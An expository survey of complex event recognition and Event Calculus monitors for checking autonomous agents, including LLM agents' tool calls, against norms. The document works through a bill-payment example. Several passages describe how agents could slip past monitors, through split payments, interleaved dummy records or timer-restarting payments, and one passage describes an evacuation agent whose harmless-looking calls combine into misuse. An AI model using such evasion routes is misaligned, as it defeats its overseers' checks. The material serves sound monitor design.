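# Complex event recognition for monitoring autonomous agents and detecting norm violations

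## Agents, events, norms and monitors

Complex event recognition is a family of computing techniques for finding larger activities in a stream of small, time-stamped records. A bank can use it to detect fraud in card transactions, and a city can use it to detect traffic jams in sensor readings. In *Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus*, Artikis, Sergot and Paliouras (2015) apply it to surveillance video. Their input consists of short activities labelled frame by frame, such as a person walking or an object appearing. Their program combines these labels to infer that somebody has left an object unattended when an object appears, it does not move, and a person is close to it at that moment.

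The same technique can be used to check autonomous agents. An observer who cannot control an agent or look inside it can still collect records of what it does and compare them, while it runs, with the rules it is supposed to follow.

An agent, in this literature, is a program, machine or person that chooses its own actions. Examples include a firm in a supply chain and a language model with access to a company's email and payment systems. Several agents that interact form a multi-agent system. Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026) explain in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* that many researchers describe such systems by norms because agents can choose to act differently from how they ought to. A norm is a stated rule about what agents may, must or must not do, and agents are able to break it. For instance, the chair of a vote may have to wait a set time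 before closing the ballot, and a merchant who keeps sending one consumer unsolicited quotes may face suspension.

Luckham and Schulte (2008), in *Event Processing Glossary*, use "event" for both the thing that happens and the record of it in a computer, and they accept the ambiguity. Monitoring calls for a stricter usage because a program has only the record to work with. Here an event is always the time-stamped record of something, such as a message, a payment, or a tool call (a request by a language-model agent to run an outside function). A payment can leave no record, two records, or one that arrives an hour late. Because records can be late, it helps to distinguish the event time, when the thing happened, from the arrival time, when its record reached the observer. A stream is a sequence of events that keeps arriving, and a trace is a stored, finished sequence.

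A complex event is a higher-level activity that a program recognises when several events satisfy a pattern, which is a formal definition with conditions on type, content, order and timing. In the glossary, the term covers any event that summarises others, including the stock market crash of 1929, although nobody agrees on exactly which trades belonged to the crash. A program that reports rule violations needs a more precise definition. Luckham and Schulte also mention in passing that a system can generate a new event when an expected event fails to occur within a given interval. This is more useful for detecting violations, because the absence of an expected event is often the only sign that an agent has broken a duty.

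A monitor is a program that reads events and classifies a norm as complied with by the agents, violated or undecided. This verdict is provisional as long as further event records could change it.

### Two lines of research

The term "complex event" comes from hardware and systems design. Luckham (2022), in *The Origins of Complex Event Processing*, recalls a 1990s Stanford University project called Rapide, which built a language and a simulator for systems with several layers of design. A designer could specify in Rapide which low-level events made up one event on the layer above. One Add instruction in a chip, for example, might involve about 20 register transfers and several hundred logic-gate operations. This made mistakes easier to find, because a wrong connection between gates, easy to miss among hundreds of operations, showed up one level higher as a failed Add instruction. The group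 later separated its analysis tools from the simulator so that they could work on any system that generates events, and Luckham described the method in *The Power of Events* (2002).

Researchers on multi-agent systems had a different problem, which was to compute from agents' past actions who was now permitted or obliged to do what. Many of them used the Event Calculus, a logic that Kowalski and Sergot (1986) introduced in *A logic-based calculus of events* for deriving from a record of events which conditions hold at which times. Classical versions did not suit monitoring because, as Bragaglia, Chesani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Reactive Event Calculus for Monitoring Global Computing Applications*, they reason about a fixed history, so every new event forces the whole computation to start again. Later versions removed this obstacle, including the Run-Time Event Calculus (RTEC), the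 program that recognises unattended objects on video. Sergot co-authored that work too. Kouvaras and colleagues now write rules for voting, electronic commerce and formal debate in RTEC's language. Computationally, an overdue receipt is much like an abandoned bag, since both are conditions that one event starts and another ends.

### Two agents that pay bills

A small invented case contains most of the difficulties. Agents a1 and a2 pay bills for one company, under two norms.

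- N1: A payment of 500 or more needs an approval for that payee, covering the amount, in the preceding 24 hours. Payments under 500 to one payee within 60 minutes that add up to 500 or more count as one payment.
- N2: An agent must file a receipt within 120 minutes of each payment.

The following events reach the monitor. Times are in minutes.

| Event time | Arrival time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | approve(a1,p7,900) |
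| 40 | 40 | pay(a1,p7,900) |
| 90 | 170 | approve(a1,p9,600) |
| 100 | 100 | pay(a1,p9,300) |
| 130 | 130 | pay(a2,p9,300) |
| 150 | 150 | receipt(a1,p7) |

Here pay(a1,p7,900) means that a1 paid 900 to payee p7, and approve(a1,p7,900) means that a1 obtained approval for payments of up to 900 to p7. N1 ties an approval to the payee and the amount, so an approval that a1 obtained also covers payments by a2. Nobody ever files a receipt for p9.

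For payee p7, the approval came 30 minutes before the payment and covered the full amount, and the receipt came 110 minutes after the payment. The agents complied with both norms.

The observer has to change their mind about p9. Neither payment of 300 needs an approval by itself, but the two are 30 minutes apart, so from minute 130 they count as one payment of 600. The stream contains no approval for p9 at that point, so an observer at minute 135 should conclude, on the records so far, that the agents have violated N1. Perhaps neither agent knew of the other's payment, and a monitor that kept a separate account for each agent would not detect the apparent violation. At minute 170, the record of an approval granted at minute 90 arrives. The approval covers 600 and predates both payments, so the agents had complied with N1 all along and the observer should withdraw the accusation.

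The rule about adding payments together applies only to N1, so under N2 each payment to p9 has its own deadline, at minutes 220 and 250. The correct verdict for each payment is "undecided" until its deadline. Both deadlines pass without a receipt, so the agents violate N2 twice.

So the correct final report is that N1 was never violated and N2 was violated twice. A badly designed monitor could report the opposite. If it discards late records, it never withdraws its report that N1 was violated, and if it checks N2 only when a receipt arrives, it misses both violations, because no receipt arrived.

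### Checking in advance and checking at run time

Model checking can sometimes prove beforehand that agents cannot violate a norm. Given a formal specification of the system, it can examine every possible execution for a violation. This gives a stronger guarantee than monitoring, which covers only the execution that actually takes place.

But model checking works only if the specification is available and the search can finish. Where different organisations run their own agents, the specification is often missing. Bragaglia and colleagues point out that even when a web service provider publishes a description of how its service behaves, nothing guarantees that the implementation matches the description, and customers cannot inspect the implementation. Each added agent also multiplies the number of combined states that the system can be in, so the search soon becomes intractable. Monitoring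 from outside avoids both problems, because it does not require knowledge of how an agent works and follows only a single execution.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, add a reason that applies to agents built on language models. In the military staff work that they study, models are components bought from vendors, who update them on their own schedule. An update may therefore replace the model that was tested at purchase. The buyer cannot retrain the model, but does control the interface between the agent and the systems it acts on.

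Checking each call at that interface separately is not enough. In one of their scenarios, an agent that organises medical evacuations makes four tool calls. It requests the protective medical marking for a flight, plans a route across the forward line, adds a mention of ammunition to a free-text field in the cargo manifest, and sends the aircraft over the line. Each call is admissible by itself, but together they put ammunition on an aircraft under medical protection, which is an improper use of the protective emblem. The two payments of 300 have the same structure, although less is at stake.

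### Preventing violations or detecting them

A company could also try to make violations impossible, which the literature calls regimentation. For example, the payment system would refuse an unapproved payment. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes regimentation as closing off some of the paths a system could take, which reduces the agents' autonomy. *Governing Governance* (2017) objects that regimentation works only if someone can build the barrier, and that it makes no allowance for exceptional cases, such as a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) says that regimenting all actions is often difficult or impossible.

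The payment example bears this out. A gate that looked at single payments would let both transfers of 300 through. A gate that added them up would block a2 at minute 130, and so stop a payment that the company had in fact approved, because the record of the approval was still on its way. For N2 a gate is no help, since agents break that norm by doing nothing. (The company could freeze further payments until the receipt appears, but that is a penalty for a violation that has already happened.)

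The alternative is to leave agents free to break a norm, detect it when they do, and respond. In an example from *Governing Governance*, a passenger who boards a train without a ticket has to pay a fine, and the guard throws off a passenger who refuses to pay. Each step depends on somebody noticing the breach, so it is a little worrying that much of the theory is built on the assumption that somebody will. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* assumes a perfect monitor for each norm and leaves monitoring techniques to other work. This simplification is fair in work about when to change norms, but in practice a company that fined its agents at minute 130 would have punished them for something they did not do.

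Prevention and detection can also overlap. Kekatos and colleagues put a monitor in front of the tools. It tries out each proposed call on a copy of its model of the world and lets the call take effect only if the verdict permits it. This form of regimentation stops violations before they do harm, but the monitor must reach its verdict from the records available at that moment, without waiting for later ones.

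### What to watch, who watches, and how

Some norms concern an agent's outward behaviour and others its internal reasoning. "Do not split a payment in order to avoid approval" is a norm on reasoning, because it depends on why a1 paid 300 and not 600. To check it, a monitor would need access to a1's architecture and internal state. N1 treats split payments as one payment whatever the motive, so a monitor can check it even when the agent is a complete black box. In open systems, where outsiders bring their own agents, anyone monitoring them can check only norms of this kind. However, such a norm treats deliberate evasion and coincidence alike. Kekatos and colleagues accept this limitation in the evacuation case. Whether the flight would amount to perfidy, the abuse of protected status to deceive an enemy, depends on an intent that no monitor can establish, so their system refuses the crossing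 on the objective facts alone.

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes monitoring by a single authority, by a subset of agents that police the others, and by agents that enforce norms on themselves. If the agents do the monitoring, the system needs no central monitor, but according to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* their programmers must build the monitoring in. The agents also need an incentive to monitor. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proposes that an agent spend a token to perform an action and earn tokens by detecting violations. When violations are inadvertent, these incentives lead to an equilibrium in which agents monitor every action and no violations remain, and simulations support the theory for systems with as few as 1,000 agents. A central monitor seems the natural choice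 for the bill-paying company because a1's own records show only one of the two payments to p9, but it would be a single point of failure.

A monitor may receive every action or only some of them, and it may observe the actions themselves or the states they bring about. Monitoring methods include finite-state machines, temporal logic and rules about events. With any of these, checking N1 starts with finding two payments in the event stream that go to the same payee, are at most 60 minutes apart, and add up to 500 or more.

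## Event patterns and how a stream is matched against them

The two payments to p9 make up a complex event, and a program needs an exact definition of a complex event to find such pairs. *Foundations of Complex Event Processing* (Bucchi, Grez and colleagues, 2017) numbers the events of a stream in order and defines a complex event as a non-empty, finite set of those numbers. *CORE* (Bucchi, Grez and colleagues, 2021), which describes a matching engine of the same name, adds the stretch of the stream over which the activity takes place, so a complex event becomes a pair ([i, j], D). The activity begins at position i and ends at position j, and D is the set of positions from i through j whose events belong to the activity.

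Numbered by arrival, the events in the payment example are the approval for p7 (1), the payment of 900 to p7 (2), the two payments to p9 (3 and 4), the receipt (5) and the late approval (6). The split payment is ([3, 4], {3, 4}). The payment to p7 together with its receipt is ([2, 5], {2, 5}). The set leaves out events 3 and 4 because they fall inside the interval but are unrelated to the payment to p7. Anyone investigating an alarm can go straight to the records in D.

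A pattern contains filters on single events, but it also specifies how several events relate to each other. A filter alone is much weaker and would miss the split payment, just as a gate that checks payments one at a time would.

Anomaly detection, by contrast, compares behaviour with what is usual. Two payments of 300 in half an hour may be routine at a company that pays many small bills, and a payment at three in the morning may be odd without breaking any rule. Heinzl and Nissl (2026) note in *SoK*, a review of how intrusion detectors reason about time, that learned detectors output a statistical score without a derivation. A pattern match comes with a derivation, consisting of the events in D and the conditions they satisfy, which one would want before accusing an agent of a violation.

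A query over stored data could find the same pair of payments at the end of the month by running once over a finished table. A pattern stays in place while events go past, and the engine should report the match when event 4 arrives. In *Complex Event Recognition in the Big Data Era*, Giatrakos, Alevizos and colleagues also contrast patterns with ordinary queries over streams. Those queries leave users to attach meaning to the results, while a pattern language lets them describe the situation of interest directly.

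### The operators

Pattern languages differ a good deal, but most build patterns from similar operators. The table lists the operators that matter for monitoring.

| Operator | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | An event's content satisfies a condition | A payment under 500 |
| Sequence | One event follows another | An approval, then a payment |
| Conjunction | Both events occur, in either order | A payment and an invoice, whichever comes first |
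| Disjunction | At least one of two events occurs | An approval by the manager or by the finance office |
| Negation | An event does not occur | No receipt after a payment |
| Iteration | An event occurs some unspecified number of times | One or more payments to p9 |
| Aggregation | A value computed over several events satisfies a condition | Payments that add up to 500 or more |
| Time window | All the events fall within a given length of time | Two payments within 60 minutes |

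The operators can be nested, and a complex event can be an event in a larger pattern. For example, a user could define "split payment" once and then use it in "split payment without approval".

A sequence pattern is sometimes stricter than people intend, because it fixes the order of events. Bucchi and colleagues give an example from farm sensors, where a temperature above 40 degrees followed by a humidity of 25% or less, both from the same sensor, suggests a fire. This sequence has three matches in a stream of nine readings. But a fire could just as well dry the air first. Replacing the sequence with a conjunction, which is in effect shorthand for "a then b, or b then a", adds a fourth match.

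Negation is harder because an absence has to be defined over a period of time. One second after any payment, nobody has filed a receipt yet, so the pattern needs a time window. The match is complete only when the window closes, and there may be no new event at that moment to trigger the engine. CORE's query language has no negation operator, so it cannot express N2. The usual remedy is to treat "a receipt is due" as a fluent, which is a condition that starts and ends.

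Diao, Immerman and Gyllstrom built their language in *SASE+* around iteration. They argue that the joins of relational stream systems cannot express it, because a join has a fixed number of inputs and the number of events is not known in advance. One of their queries adds up the trading volume of Google shares in the four hours after a piece of bad news. In another, each new share price must exceed the average of the prices selected so far, so whether an event qualifies depends on the events already in the match.

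### Which events a match may skip or share

In a pattern such as "a, then b", the operators leave open whether other events may come between a and b, so a selection policy must specify this. Giatrakos and colleagues illustrate the common policies on the stream a1 b1 a2 a3 c1 b2, where the letter gives each event's type. For example, a could be an approval, b a payment and c an irrelevant event. The table adds two policies from complex event logic, the formal language of Bucchi and colleagues, with results worked out from the policies' definitions.

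| Selection policy | Matches of "a, then b" |
|---|---|
| Strict contiguity | a1 b1 |
| Skip-till-next-match | a1 b1, a2 b2, a3 b2 |
| Skip-till-any-match | a1 b1, a1 b2, a2 b2, a3 b2 |
| NXT | a1 b1, a1 b2 |
| LAST | a1 b1, a3 b2 |

Under strict contiguity, the matched events must be adjacent in the stream. Skip-till-next-match lets the engine skip irrelevant events but requires it to take the next relevant one, so a1 pairs only with b1. Skip-till-any-match allows every combination in the right order. Among matches that end at the same event, NXT keeps only the one with the oldest events, and LAST keeps only the one with the most recent.

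Bucchi and colleagues offer NXT as a precise version of the idea behind skip-till-next-match, which earlier work had defined only through an algorithm. Yet the two give different results on this very short stream. Giatrakos and colleagues say that there is no consensus on what the policies mean, and that FlinkCEP, the pattern engine built on the Flink platform, defines similar notions differently in some cases. When Bucchi and colleagues tested CORE and its competitors on queries that partition a stream by an attribute, every system gave a different output. A company that moves its patterns from one engine to another should probably retest them from scratch.

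The stricter policies have a further weakness for monitoring, because an agent can evade them. Strict contiguity would find the payments to p9 because they are adjacent in the stream, but any unrelated record between them would have hidden them. Partition contiguity, an intermediate policy, first splits the stream by an attribute such as the payee, then requires events to be adjacent within each part. This helps with unrelated records, but an agent can still evade a pattern for two adjacent payments that total at least 500 by paying p9 300, then 1, then 300.

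Skip-till-next-match can also miss matches because it is greedy. Diao and colleagues give the share prices 1, 2, 7, 3, 4, 5, 6. The longest rising sequence is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, but an engine that must accept every relevant event takes the 7 and then finds nothing higher. To find the longer sequence, it must be able to skip an event that qualifies.

A consumption policy determines whether an event that has been part of one match can be part of another. Suppose the pattern is an approval followed by a payment, and the stream contains two approvals and then three payments, a1 a2 b1 b2 b3. The engine can skip events freely and produces the match with the oldest approval first. If events can be reused without limit, each approval pairs with each payment, giving six matches. If each event can be in at most two matches, there are four matches, none of which include b3. If each match uses up its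 events, the only matches are a1 b1 and a2 b2.

Whether matches can reuse events can change the norm. Under unlimited reuse, one approval covers any number of payments. If matches use up their events, each approval covers only one payment, and a monitor would report b3 as unapproved. N1 does not specify which policy is meant, so an engineer who picks the second for speed adds a rule that nobody in the company wrote.

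Consumption can also hide violations. In their speed tests, Bucchi and colleagues made every engine discard all earlier events as soon as it found a match, because Esper and SASE supported no other policy. Suppose a monitor for split payments did this and a third payment of 300 went to p9 at minute 140. The monitor would already have discarded the first two payments, and 300 alone is under the threshold, so it would raise no alarm even though the total would be 900 against an approval for 600.

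### Matching with an automaton

In a notation close to that of SASE+, the pattern for a payment split in two is:

```
PATTERN  SEQ(PAY x, PAY y)
WHERE    x.amount < 500  and  y.amount < 500
         and  x.payee = y.payee
         and  x.amount + y.amount >= 500
WITHIN   60 minutes
```

Many engines turn a pattern like this into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Here three states are enough: nothing found yet, one small payment found, and pair found. Each rule has a condition on the incoming event and an action. In the automata of Bucchi and colleagues, the action either marks the event as part of the match or skips it.

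A partial match is a run of the automaton that has started but not yet finished. For the split-payment pattern, it has to store the payee, amount and time of the first payment so that the engine can compare them with those of the second. The following table shows the pattern being run on the example, with free skipping and without consumption.

| Arrival | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | approve(a1,p7,900) | None, as this is not a payment |
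| 40 | pay(a1,p7,900) | None, as 900 is not under 500 |
| 100 | pay(a1,p9,300) | Opens a partial match, which can wait for a second payment until 160 |
| 130 | pay(a2,p9,300) | Completes the match: same payee, 30 minutes apart, 600 in total. Also opens a partial match of its own, which can wait until 190 |
| 150 | receipt(a1,p7) | None |
| 170 | approve(a1,p9,600) | None, as this is not a payment |

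The payment at minute 40 fails the filter because it is large enough to need approval on its own, and a separate pattern for single payments covers it. At minute 130, the engine completes the match that began at 100, starts a new partial match in case another payment follows, and keeps a copy of the old partial match that skips the event at 130. That copy allows a payment at minute 155, for example, to pair with the one at 100. The copy expires after minute 160, when its window closes, and the engine can then free the memory.

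The pattern does not specify who makes the payments, so a2's payment completes a match that a1's payment opened. Partitioning the stream by agent is an easy mistake, and it would have prevented this match.

As it stands, the pattern covers only half of the rule about adding payments together. An agent that pays 200 three times within the hour spends 600, and no two of the payments reach 500. To catch this, the pattern needs iteration and aggregation:

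```
PATTERN  SEQ(PAY+ b[])
WHERE    [payee]  and  b[i].amount < 500
WITHIN   60 minutes
HAVING   sum(b[].amount) >= 500
```

The plus sign stands for one or more payments, and [payee] requires that they all go to the same payee. The first payment of 200 now opens a partial match, the second extends the match and brings the total to 400, and the third brings the total to 600 and completes the match.

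Either pattern finds only the payments that N1 adds together. Whether the agents have violated N1 also depends on the absence of an approval.

### Why the number of matches explodes

Partial matches use most of the computing resources in matching. Suppose agents make n small payments to one payee within an hour. With free skipping, a pattern for pairs of payments has at most n(n − 1)/2 matches, or 190 for 20 payments. Patterns for longer sequences can have more matches, but for a fixed length the number grows only as a power of n.

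Iteration produces many more matches. Each new payment can join any existing selection or be left out of it, and it can also start a selection of its own, so M selections become 2M + 1. Starting from none, this gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2^n − 1, the number of non-empty subsets of n events. For n = 20 it is 1,048,575. The condition on the sum hardly reduces this number. If every payment is 300, it removes only the 20 single-payment selections, and the monitor would report one situation 1,048,555 times.

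To keep matching manageable, engine designers have restricted the selection policy, postponed work until a match looks likely, spread the computation over several machines, and dropped events or partial matches when the load gets too high. Dropping them is acceptable for a rough picture of a market, but a norm monitor that does so will miss violations, possibly just when agents are busiest.

N1 has a simpler solution because all amounts are positive. If any subset of the small payments from the last hour reaches 500, so does their total. The monitor can therefore keep one running total per payee, adding each small payment and subtracting it once it is more than an hour old, without checking any subsets. Not every norm allows such a shortcut, and the norm's author has to notice when one does.

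### What complex event logic proves

Bucchi and colleagues found a general solution for patterns that use only unary filters, which each look at one event at a time. They split the work into reading events and listing matches, and proved a bound for each. The time to process a new event is constant, regardless of how many events came before. After each event, the engine can list the matches that end there with a constant delay between one and the next, not counting the time it takes to write each match out.

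The algorithm can keep track of a million partial matches in constant time per event because it doesn't store them one by one. For each state of the automaton, it keeps a list of nodes, each of which holds the position of one event and a link to an earlier list. When an event arrives that extends the partial matches in a state, the algorithm creates a single node for that event and links it to the whole existing list. When it skips the event, it carries the list over unchanged. Each path along the links back to the beginning represents one partial match. For 20 payments under iteration, a few dozen nodes can represent all 1,048,575 selections, since the number of paths can double with every new node.

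The original algorithm had no time windows and kept every run forever. CORE adds windows by arranging the links so that the listing procedure reaches the most recently started matches first. The procedure can stop when it reaches a match that began too long ago, because all the remaining matches are also too old. The time per event therefore does not depend on the length of the window either.

The constant time per event still depends on the pattern. To avoid listing the same match twice, the algorithm needs an automaton with at most one run for each match, and converting an ordinary automaton into this form can make it exponentially larger. CORE converts the automaton piece by piece as it reads the stream. Its designers did not see this growth in their tests, but they accept that patterns with complicated nesting could cause it. The time per event also depends on the selection policy. It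 is proportional to the size of the automaton for NXT and LAST, but the proven bounds are exponential in that size for strict contiguity and for MAX, a policy that keeps only matches not contained in larger ones.

If a pattern has a million matches, listing them takes a million steps, however short each step is. In the CORE experiments, the engines listed at most the first thousand matches for each event that completed a match. A monitor rarely needs more than one, and LAST seems a sensible choice because it gives the most recent explanation with little computation.

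### What the proof leaves out

The restriction to unary filters excludes the split-payment pattern, which compares two events by payee and by amount. Bucchi and colleagues explain the restriction with a pattern in which all readings must come from the same sensor, whichever sensor that is. To check this, an engine has to store values from earlier events to compare with later ones. There is no limit on how many values it may have to store, so an automaton with a fixed number of states cannot do this.

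CORE can enforce the "same payee" condition with its PARTITION BY clause, which splits the stream by an attribute and runs the algorithm separately on each part. It cannot check the sum, because it has no aggregation and its filters still apply only to single events.

For two payments in whole units, one could rewrite the condition in unary form. Two amounts x and y add up to 500 or more exactly when, for some whole number v from 1 to 499, x is at least v and y is at least 500 − v. The pattern becomes a disjunction of 499 cases, each with filters on single events only. If the company counts in cents, there are 49,999 cases, and the amount of computation that the proof treats as constant grows with them. The limit is therefore more about practical computation than about what the logic can express in principle.

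Time limits are a separate difficulty. In *Complex event recognition under time constraints*, García and Riveros (2025) note that every pattern language has a time window, but it usually applies only to the whole pattern. N1 contains two limits, 24 hours for the approval and 60 minutes for the payments. García and Riveros extend complex event logic to allow limits on any part of a pattern or on the gap between two parts. In the fire example, a second hot reading must confirm the first within one second, and the whole pattern must fit within five seconds.

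Such patterns can be evaluated by adding clocks to the automaton, but constant time per event is guaranteed only for a class of deterministic automata with a single clock. The guarantee does not cover a pattern for an approval followed by two payments, which would need two clocks running at once, one started at the approval and one at the first payment.

They also assume that time stamps strictly increase as events arrive, and they leave other cases to future work. The payment example breaks this assumption at minute 170, when a record with event time 90 arrives after one with event time 150. CORE avoids the problem by using arrival time for everything, but the approval for p9 then counts as coming after both payments. A search for an approval followed by two payments would find nothing, even though the events happened in that order.

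Heinzl and Nissl cite complex event logic as a case where researchers have proved that the evaluation is correct, but they stress that such a proof does not make the input true or complete. They also explain that a late record that only adds true facts can overturn a finding that something did not occur, but not a finding that certain events did. Such a record could therefore overturn the finding that nobody had approved the payments at 100 and 130, but not the match of the payments themselves.

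## States that last and how their intervals are computed

Whether the payments to p9 violated N1 depends on whether an approval was in force at minutes 100 and 130. The approval is an event at minute 90, but being approved is a condition that lasts 24 hours. N2 also concerns a lasting condition, since a receipt is due from the time an agent pays until the agent files it or the deadline passes.

Event patterns can express such conditions only indirectly. Suppose the company adds a rule that a suspended agent may not make payments. As an event pattern, a violation is a suspension followed by a payment, with no reinstatement in between. The suspension may be months old, so no time window is certain to be long enough. If there are several grounds for suspension and several ways to end one, the pattern needs a branch for each, and every other rule that mentions suspension has to repeat those branches.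 It is easier to write a single definition of when an agent is suspended and refer to it in each rule.

### Events, fluents and inertia

The Event Calculus represents lasting states as fluents, which can have different values at different times. RTEC, its dialect for streams, represents time as whole numbers. Artikis and colleagues gave RTEC five main predicates for events and fluents, and Kouvaras and colleagues still use them.

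| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| happensAt(E, T) | Event E happens at time T |
| initiatedAt(F=V, T) | A period in which fluent F has value V starts at T |
| terminatedAt(F=V, T) | A period in which F has value V ends at T |
| holdsAt(F=V, T) | F has value V at T |
| holdsFor(F=V, I) | I lists the maximal intervals in which F has value V |

A maximal interval is the longest unbroken stretch of time during which a fluent keeps one value. Usually the user writes rules for what initiates and terminates a value, and the engine works out the rest. For N2, the user could start with these:

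```
initiatedAt(receipt_state(Ag,P)=due, T)  <-
    happensAt(pay(Ag,P,Amount), T)
terminatedAt(receipt_state(Ag,P)=due, T) <-
    happensAt(receipt(Ag,P), T)
```

A receipt from agent Ag for payee P becomes due when Ag pays P, and it stops being due when Ag files it.

Neither rule covers minute 41, when nothing happens. RTEC fills such gaps with the law of inertia, under which a fluent keeps its value until an event changes it. *An Event Calculus Production Rule System for Reasoning* (2015) presents inertia as a solution to the frame problem, the difficulty that a logical description of change must also account for everything an event leaves unchanged. Without inertia, the company would need a rule stating that a2's payment to p9 does not affect a1's duty to file a receipt for p7, and many more like it.

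*Efficient Temporal Datalog Materialisation for Composite Event Recognition* (Mantenoglou, 2026) writes inertia as two rules. A fluent has a value at time T if something initiated that value at T − 1, or if the fluent already had the value at T − 1 and nothing terminated it then. The payment at minute 40 makes a receipt due from minute 41. The receipt is still due at minute 150, when a1 files it, but not at 151. The interval is (40,150], which excludes its start and includes its end. Artikis and colleagues use the reverse convention, so it is worth checking which one an engine follows. With (start, end] intervals, an approval does not cover a payment made in the same minute.

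Inertia also means that a state continues when the records stop. In *Event Calculus for Run-Time Reasoning*, Mantenoglou and Artikis define a state for ships travelling at high speed near the coast. It starts when a speed reading is above a threshold, and ends when a reading is at or below the threshold or the ship leaves the coastal area. If the ship's transmitter fails, the state continues indefinitely unless another rule ends it when the signals stop. Similarly, if the record of a receipt is lost, the receipt stays due. RTEC treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so it does not distinguish a receipt that was never filed from one that was filed but not recorded.

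A fluent has at most one value at a time, because initiating one value terminates any other. It may also have no value. Artikis and colleagues point out that setting a fluent to false always ends the value true, but the value true can end without the fluent becoming false. This lets a user distinguish an approval that has expired from one that the manager refused.

### The interval algorithm

To find when a fluent F has value V, RTEC uses a procedure that Mantenoglou, Pitsikalis and Artikis, in *Stream Reasoning with Cycles*, describe in these steps:

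1. Collect all the times at which a rule initiates F=V.
2. If there are any, collect all the times at which F=V breaks, either because a rule terminates it or because F takes a different value.
3. Pair each initiation with the first break after it.
4. Ignore any further initiations between the two.

The engine can then determine whether F has value V at time T just by checking whether T lies in one of the resulting intervals.

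In the payment example, each fluent has one initiation and one break:

| Receipt due | Initiation | First later break | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a1 for p7 | 40 | 150, receipt filed | (40,150] |
| From a1 for p9 | 100 | 220, deadline | (100,220] |
| From a2 for p9 | 130 | 250, deadline | (130,250] |

At minute 200, the two payments to p9 have no break yet, so RTEC leaves their intervals open. This means that the receipt has been due since minute 100 or 130 and is still due.

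Ignoring further initiations usually gives the desired result. If the company suspends an agent twice and then reinstates it, the agent has been suspended for one unbroken period. Ignoring them also keeps the output small, because twenty initiations produce at most twenty intervals, whereas iteration over twenty payments produced over a million matches.

However, this step can hide a violation of N2. Suppose a1 pays p7 a second time, at minute 60. The fluent then has initiations at 40 and 60, and the receipt at 150 ends the single interval (40,150]. N2 requires a receipt for each payment, so one is still missing, but no fluent records it. To prevent this, the fluent needs a payment number as another argument, and each receipt must include the number of its payment. The definition above works on the example only because neither agent pays the same payee twice.

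### Deadlines as effects that expire

No event in the stream marks minute 220, so neither of the two rules for receipts explains the break there. In the original RTEC, an event could change a fluent only at the moment the event happened. Mantenoglou, Pitsikalis and Artikis, in *Reasoning over Streams of Events with Delayed Effects*, extend the language with facts like this one:

```
fi(receipt_state(Ag,P)=due, receipt_state(Ag,P)=overdue, 120)
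```

The term fi stands for "future initiation". When a receipt becomes due at time T, it becomes overdue at T + 120 unless something ends the value "due" before then. The payment to p7 schedules this change for minute 160, but the receipt at 150 cancels it. Nothing cancels the changes for p9, so the receipts become overdue at minutes 220 and 250, and these are the two violations of N2. Each change also ends the value "due", because a fluent has only one value at a time. Another rule should end the value "overdue" when an agent files a receipt late.

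Such facts can form a chain. In an e-commerce example, a merchant's offer becomes close to expiring and then expires, unless the consumer accepts it. The company could add a similar intermediate state after 90 minutes, so that an agent gets a reminder before the deadline.

In Mantenoglou's rules for this mechanism, a termination cancels the scheduled change only if it comes strictly before the deadline. A receipt for p9 from a1 at exactly minute 220 would therefore be too late, although most people would say that it came "within 120 minutes" of the payment. If time is measured in whole minutes, setting the delay to 121 makes that receipt count as on time.

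By default, initiating the same value again before the deadline does not postpone the change. The user can add a p fact so that each repeated initiation does postpone it.

Approvals need postponement. Suppose the manager approves payments of up to 900 to p7 at minute 10 and renews the approval at minute 700. Under N1, an approval is valid for 1,440 minutes, so the renewal should cover payments until minute 2140. Without postponement, the approval lapses at minute 1450, and this earlier lapse cancels the change scheduled for minute 2140. The monitor would then raise a false alarm for every large payment to p7 from minute 1451 to minute 2140. With postponement, the approval lasts until minute 2140.

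Postponement would let an agent evade the receipt norm. If there is one fluent for each agent and payee, a1 could pay p7 every 110 minutes, and each payment would restart the timer, so its receipts would never become overdue. The two norms therefore need opposite settings, even though they look similar.

Mantenoglou and colleagues note that the fi mechanism can only change a fluent from one of its own values to another. This suits N2, since "due" and "overdue" are two states of the same receipt, but it can't directly suspend an agent an hour after its receipt becomes overdue. Instead, the user can have the receipt change to a further state, such as "escalated", after 60 minutes, and have the start of that state initiate the suspension. Rules can refer to the start of a state because RTEC generates an event at the start and end of every maximal interval.

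### Combining intervals

RTEC provides three operations on lists of intervals for conditions that depend on other conditions and not directly on events. The table applies them to a1's two receipts, which are due over (40,150] and (100,220].

| Operation | When does a1 owe... | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Union | at least one receipt? | (40,220] |
| Intersection | both receipts? | (100,150] |
| Relative complement | the receipt for p9 but not the one for p7? | (150,220] |

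The rule for the union is:

```
holdsFor(owes_receipt(a1)=true, I) <-
    holdsFor(receipt_state(a1,p7)=due, I1),
    holdsFor(receipt_state(a1,p9)=due, I2),
    union_all([I1,I2], I)
```

The result is a single interval because the two periods overlap. If a1 had filed the receipt for p7 at minute 80, the union would be two intervals, (40,80] and (100,220].

Artikis and colleagues call a fluent simple if its rules state what initiates and terminates it, and statically determined if its rules combine the intervals of other fluents. A statically determined fluent holds exactly when the formula over those other fluents holds, so inertia does not apply to it. Artikis and colleagues define "two people are moving together" both ways. As a simple fluent it takes six rules, three for how it starts (either person starts walking, or the two come close) and three for how it ends (either person stops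 walking, or the two move apart). As a statically determined fluent it takes one rule, which intersects the periods when the first person is walking, the second is walking, and the two are close.

Rules can also combine these operations. In the maritime rules of Mantenoglou and Artikis, a ship is anchored or moored if it has stopped far from any port but inside an anchorage, or if it has stopped near a port. The engine intersects the intervals of the two conditions in the first case, takes the union of the result with the intervals of the second case, and drops any interval shorter than a minimum length.

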